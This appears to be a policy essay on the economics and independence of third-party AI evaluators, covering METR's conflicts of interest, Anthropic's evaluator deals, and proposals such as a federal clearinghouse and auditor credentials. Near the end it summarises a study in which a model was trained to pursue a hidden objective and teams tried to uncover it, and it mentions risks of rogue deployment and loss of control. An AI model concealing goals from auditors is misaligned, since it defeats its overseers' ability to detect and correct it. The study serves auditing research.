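Car owners in New York State get emissions tests at private garages, and the state caps the price. For *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. They compared each garage's pass rate with its number of nearby competitors.

Garages with more competitors passed a higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing their car. The researchers conclude that competition pushed garages towards illegal leniency, partly because they couldn't compete freely on price. New garages seem to have used leniency to win their first customers.

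The researchers didn't assign competitors at random, so areas with many garages may have differed in other ways. But the link between failing a car and losing its owner as a customer makes their explanation more convincing. The owner wants a pass, and most of the harm from a dirty exhaust falls on other people.

AI developers have a similar reason to prefer a favourable report. If a developer can choose among many testers, new investment could make testing less reliable, because a new firm with no reputation may be tempted to attract clients the way the New York garages did. Lizzeri's more hopeful result depends on certifiers keeping their promises, which these garages often didn't do.

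### The dispute over METR's independence

Public debate about testers' independence in 2026 was mostly about METR, which accepts no money from AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role to that of supervisors placed inside banks. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check on the company.

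Gyges's most serious objection concerns METR's personal ties to people at AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

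Gyges's financial argument is less direct. The free credits that METR takes from developers are worth a lot of money, even though it can't pay salaries with them. METR also received $10 million through a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

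Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes a similar argument about the whole field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an environmental inspector with the same links to BP and Shell.

METR has answered some of these concerns with rules and disclosures. It can't accept donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. METR says its supporters include several large American foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and that a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether a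 reasonable outsider would then have "materially less trust in the assessment".

That is a demanding test, because an accurate report can fail it. Critics don't have to show that a friendship or donation changed a result. None of the criticisms described here identifies a METR finding that was wrong, and METR has published conclusions that developers can't have welcomed, such as its warning about rogue deployments. But outsiders can't easily check for findings that METR softened or never pursued.

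The most serious weakness may be that METR depends on Anthropic for access. METR has about 35 employees by its own count, while Anthropic has thousands. METR receives no fee, but Anthropic can end the arrangement, so METR has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. Gyges thinks Anthropic should have signed an agreement with an auditor that had enforceable oversight powers.

METR obtained the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information from METR's November report on the company, and to say whether the findings depended on that information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the hidden evidence, but they know how much they are relying on METR's word.

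Existing rules deal poorly with this kind of pressure. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for overlooking evaluators' recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore negotiate a job with a company while assessing it. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

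Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would reduce testing capacity. If a ban on assessing recent employers or close friends' employers excluded a third of METR's staff from a project, about 23 people would remain, including those who run the office. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move in either direction between developers and auditors. These would reduce conflicts but also make auditing jobs less attractive to researchers who might later want to work for a developer.

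Some evaluators charge their clients. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price because it believes the field needs properly paid evaluators to grow. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest off the relevant project. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favour a client, but the client can still choose not to hire the evaluator again.

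### Anthropic's case against paying its own evaluator

Anthropic doesn't claim that its arrangement with Accenture is ideal. According to Stanciuc, it said that pooled or government sources should fund evaluators, but that neither existed yet. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for survival, but it has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with frontier developers. On a plain reading, Accenture fails that condition because of its large Claude Code deployment.

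Financial auditing has had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and about $27 million for other services to it. Andersen would have risked losing both sources of income if it had criticised Enron. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts.

Anthropic has also brought in METR and SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators, as the open letter recommends, makes it harder for one lenient firm to decide the outcome, but Anthropic still chooses all of them.

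### What each proposal would do for investment

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the most complete alternative, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Private firms would still run the tests, under government oversight. The paper argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers themselves.

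Testers would have less to lose by reporting faults if a neutral body assigned their audits. Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future profit to a tester, and reporting a serious fault cuts the chance of keeping that client from 90% to 50%. Reporting the fault then costs the tester $0.8 million in expected profit. If a clearinghouse assigns the next audit regardless of the result, the tester avoids that loss.

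New firms could also enter more easily, because they could get work without first persuading a developer to hire them. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid $5 million a year, the clearinghouse would have $30 million, enough for 30 audits at the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their second level. That would be a much better basis for hiring staff than a few private contracts. But the fees are optional, so the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to stay out, and if two of the six left, the fund would fall to $20 million.

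Tech Policy Press published a plan for a similar pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with advice from industry and civil society. Outside management could ease concerns about competition law when rival companies pool resources. To qualify, an assessor would need a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. Those requirements are sensible, but a new firm has no record, so the fund might mainly support established organisations unless it also paid for trial projects.

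Brundage and colleagues would concentrate on supervising the auditors, through a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers shopping for a favourable auditor, and more research into other ways to pay auditors.

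The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors. In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left this market after the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB. The auditors that left tended to be of lower quality, and their clients seem to have received better audits from the replacements. A similar body for AI testing might therefore reduce the number of testers and still improve testing. However, frontier AI testing has very few firms, so it could not lose testers as easily as accounting lost small auditors.

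Brundage and colleagues also propose credentials for auditors, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities. A small biosecurity group could then qualify for biosecurity work without learning to audit a company's reports of its computing power. Credentials would cost less than a clearinghouse or a new oversight body, but they wouldn't bring auditors customers by themselves. Medical device makers, for example, hardly used the private inspectors that the FDA accredited.

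| Proposal | Who would choose and pay the tester | Who would check the tester | Likely effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, using developers' optional fees | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | Steadier income and easier entry, while developers stay in |
| Tech Policy Press's pooled fund | The fund would pay | The fund, through its entry rules | Steadier income, mainly for established testers |
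| Brundage and colleagues' oversight body | Usually the developer | A non-profit with government-approved standards | Higher costs for every tester, but less undercutting by careless ones |
| Brundage and colleagues' credentials | Usually the developer | The accrediting programme | Easier entry for specialists, but little new demand |

Investors may care more about demand than about any of these safeguards. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at one of its events thought industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak, and that this made venture capitalists hesitant. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, so it has an interest in showing that the market needs help. Of these safeguards, only pooled money would pay for tests directly, though oversight and credentials might raise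 demand if they led customers to trust the results more.

Legal liability could also make auditors more careful. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report, raises the possibility that auditors could be liable for false assurance. A large firm would have to weigh that risk before approving a doubtful model. A small one with $2 million in the bank can't pay for a $500 million disaster, so it might ignore the threat or stay out of the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who follow established best practices. That would make entering the market less risky, but someone would first have to decide what those practices are.

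### Recognising testers before settling the tests

A well-paid and honest tester can still measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's law on hiring software, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The Center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little agreement on the key risks and that it is still notoriously hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what it should.

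Access doesn't solve that problem. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised evaluators access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing for the risk of losing control of AI. There are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, wants outsiders to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators, and developers would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

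Publishing reports could work as a check without an accreditor or an agreed test, but only if developers allow it. Anthropic's redactions in November left readers with little to check, though Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Letting a public body read the full report might partly substitute for publication, and Brundage and colleagues would give regulators this access in some cases.

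The experimental support for these proposals comes entirely from Gujarat, where neutral assignment, central payment and repeat checks were tested only in combination. There is no comparable experiment on credentials, waiting periods, optional fees or an oversight body. The Federation of American Scientists' plan is the closest to the Gujarat system, but factories in Gujarat couldn't opt out of being audited.

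Repeat checks would be harder for AI than in Gujarat, where technicians could measure the same chimney again with a familiar method. A second team could rerun part of an AI evaluation using the first team's records, provided the developer kept the tested version of the model available. If the clearinghouse commissioned $30 million of audits a year, and a repeat cost half as much as the original, rechecking a fifth of the work would cost $3 million. Rechecking could catch a tester that invented results or skipped steps, but it couldn't show that the evaluation was a good measure of danger.

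An authority could recognise testers on some criteria before anyone agrees on test methods, by checking their finances, security, record-keeping and freedom to publish, and whether a second team gets similar results. California's SB 813 is a step towards this because applicants propose their own methods. OSHA's recognition of electrical laboratories is a poor model for this early stage because it ties each laboratory to named test standards.

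Technical skill is harder to judge without an agreed method, but an examiner can plant a fault and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The teams chose their own techniques, so the exercise compared their results without a standard test.

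One exercise with four teams and one planted goal is too little evidence to support an accreditation system, and an accidental fault may be harder to find than a planted one. But a larger set of such exercises would let an authority recognise capable teams early and renew that recognition every year or two as models change. Investors could then fund a team's skills without guessing which test method a standards body will choose.
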